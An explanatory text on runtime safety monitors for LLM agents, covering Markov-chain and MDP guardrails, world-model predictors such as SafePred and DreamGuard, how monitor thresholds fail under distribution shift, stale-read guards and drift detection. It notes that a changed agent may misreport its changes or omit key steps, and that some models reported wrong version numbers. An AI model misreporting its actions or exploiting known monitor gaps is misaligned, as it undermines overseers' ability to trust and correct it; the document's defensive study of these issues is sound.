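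A learned Markov chain goes out of date when an agent starts choosing its actions differently, while a learned MDP stays correct as long as each action has the same effects. Suppose a coding agent can test a change before releasing it, with a 5% risk of breaking the product, or release it untested, with a 60% risk. If the agent tests 90% of its changes, a chain learned from its runs gives a risk of 10.5%. Then the operator installs a new language model that tests only half of them. The true risk rises to 32.5%, but the chain still gives 10.5%. The MDP stores the two risks separately, so both remain correct, provided the new language model writes code of the same quality.

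However, the MDP alone shows only that the risk lies between 5% and 60%, depending on what the agent does. Koohestani and colleagues suggest warning when the lowest achievable probability of failure exceeds a threshold. Here the lowest is 5%, so a 20% threshold would produce no warning even if the agent never tested anything. A shield avoids this problem by evaluating each proposed action separately, so it would allow the tested release and block the untested one.

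### World models in place of counts

Counting requires a person or program to define the states. Other guardrails use a neural world model to predict an action's consequences.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model to guard agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. For example, an agent might get one project running by changing the computer's main Python installation, but this can break other software that depends on the old version. The world model receives the proposed action, the current screen, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a list of safety rules. It describes the action's immediate and long-term consequences and lists the rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent has to propose another action and revise its plan.

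Chen and colleagues tested this with an agent based on GPT-4o. The share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on one benchmark and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another, and the agent also completed more tasks. On tasks with delayed risks, compliance without the long-term prediction was 93.1%, about the same as with no guardrail. The researchers also trained a small world model on 1,417 examples of larger models' predictions. Those examples came from one of the benchmarks they later used to test it, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tasks.

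*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller neural network, which keeps a running numerical summary of the agent's actions and observations. Lin and colleagues first trained the network to predict what the agent would observe next, then to give one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent may find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file. The guardrail combines the two scores to decide whether to let an action through, and takes about 25 milliseconds per decision.

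To set the alarm thresholds, the researchers recorded each safe run's highest score. With 99 safe runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new safe run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, but only if the run comes from the same distribution as the 99.

In tests, the method did worse when that condition failed. On new runs from the benchmark used for calibration, 3.7% of safe runs set off an alarm. With the same thresholds, the rate was 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks. The share of unsafe runs it caught fell from 96.3% on the calibration benchmark to between 74% and 77% on the others. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from each new setting.

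Neither world model learns during use. DreamGuard updates its running summary at every step, but the network's weights and thresholds stay fixed. As with a robot's position estimate, the summary can be up to date even when the underlying model is outdated.

| Guardrail | What it learns | What changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | A Markov chain | Only the current state |
| AgentGuard | An MDP of the agent's tool calls | The transition probabilities |
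| TriCEGAR | A similar MDP, including its states | The probabilities and, after a rebuild, the states |
| SafePred | A language model, sometimes fine-tuned | Only the input, such as recent steps and the plan |
| DreamGuard | A small neural network and alarm thresholds | Only the summary of the run and its risk scores |

### When agents receive more predictions

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent becomes safer the more it has to rely on predictions. Using four language models, the study compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could ask for one before acting, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. The same language model normally served as both agent and predictor.

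The agents worked on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The table gives a safety score out of 100 for the office tasks and the percentage of household runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

| Agent | Office: none | Optional | Required | Household: none | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
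| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The required check raised the office safety score for all four models, but in the household tasks it helped only Gemini. With the check, the models processed about six times as much text in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks. Optional predictions made little consistent difference. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks, yet its result still fell by 5.5 points, so differences of that size can arise without predictions.

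This is partly because the predictions were often poor. On recorded runs, several of the seven predictors that Zhao and colleagues tested missed many more dangers when predicting beyond the next step, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is misleading when danger is rare, because a predictor that never warns is still 95% accurate if 95 of 100 steps are safe.

Better predictions might not be enough to prevent violations, however. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, its office safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut the completion score to 13.7. A higher safety score therefore does not show that the predictions were useful, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules. Even feedback from trying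 each action in an isolated copy of the environment did not prevent later violations.

The study tested general ways of using predictions, not SafePred or DreamGuard themselves. Its results still matter for any plan to keep a world model up to date, because updating the model can make the agent safer only if better predictions lead to better decisions.

### How a monitor goes out of date

There is little research on how long evidence about an agent stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 dealt mainly with validity over time, compared with 105 on behaviour.

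An agent's monitor can become stale for several reasons, and each calls for different treatment of the old data.

| What changes | What becomes outdated | Old data that may still be useful |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | How often the agent chooses each action, and how well it carries it out | Results of tool calls that do not depend on the agent's skill |
| The tools | The list of actions, and sometimes the list of states | Records of tools that have not changed |
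| The agent's memory | Its behaviour in states that look the same to the monitor | Runs with similar memories |
| The tasks | How often each situation occurs | Records of the same kind of task |

When an agent gets a new tool, the model may need new states as well as new probabilities. If the agent can now send email, a monitor that tracks only files cannot represent a leak by email, no matter how many runs it records. The agent's memory, like the robot's wheel wear, belongs in the state if it affects what happens next.

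Operators usually know when they have installed a new model or tool, so they can start a new record at that point. An agent's memory may change after every run, which is closer to gradual drift and calls for a window or discounting. These are all real changes in the monitored system, but a monitor's estimates can also move a long way when the agent has not changed, because they are still based on little data, such as 30 runs.

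Koohestani and colleagues' software can calculate how probable each run is under the model. One improbable run may be chance, but a series of them suggests that the agent or its environment has changed. However, an evolving model also learns from those runs, so if the agent gradually becomes more reckless, the updated model will stop rating reckless runs as improbable. Comparing new runs with a frozen copy of an earlier model avoids this.

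### Stale information that is still good enough

An agent's own information can also be out of date. Suppose an agent reads that a copy of a database has passed its checks and decides to put it into use, but another program changes the record before the agent acts. The action is no longer safe if the record now shows a failed check, but an added audit note changes nothing important.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, September 2026) compared ways of handling such changes in 16 kinds of operation on a real database. One guard blocked the action if anything had changed, and another if the record's version number had changed. A third ignored version numbers and checked whether the conditions for a safe action still held at the moment of the database write.

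| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks after any change | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
| Blocks after a new version of the record | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
| Checks the safety conditions | 0 | 0% | 74.4% |

Without a guard, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. The test was designed to force a change between reading and writing, so this rate does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. The condition check was as safe as the others only for dangers its authors had listed. When Zheng and colleagues tried five unlisted dangers, the check missed all five.

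The same reasoning applies to a stale filter. Shutting an agent down after every change is safe but wasteful, and it is better to check whether the change affects anything the filter's guarantee depends on. Software can look up whether a database copy has passed its checks, but operators have to test a new language model to find out whether it makes careless errors more often.

The study also found that the version check worked when the surrounding software recorded which version the agent had read. When the check relied on the version number that the agent itself reported, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models often reported the wrong number.

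Drift detection should run outside the agent and use records that the agent cannot edit. An agent that has changed may not report the change accurately, and its summary of a run may leave out the step that mattered.

New information also needs checking before it enters the agent's memory or the monitor's counts. One wrong note in memory can affect every later run, and one mislabelled run can lower the estimated risk of a dangerous action. The software can hold new entries in a separate store until they pass the check, and record where each entry came from so operators can remove it later.

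If tests confirm that an agent has become less safe, operators can return to the last version that passed. They should restore the language model, tools, memory and monitor together, because a monitor trained on one version of an agent may be less accurate on another. A rollback cannot recall an email or undo a payment, so such actions need to be checked beforehand.
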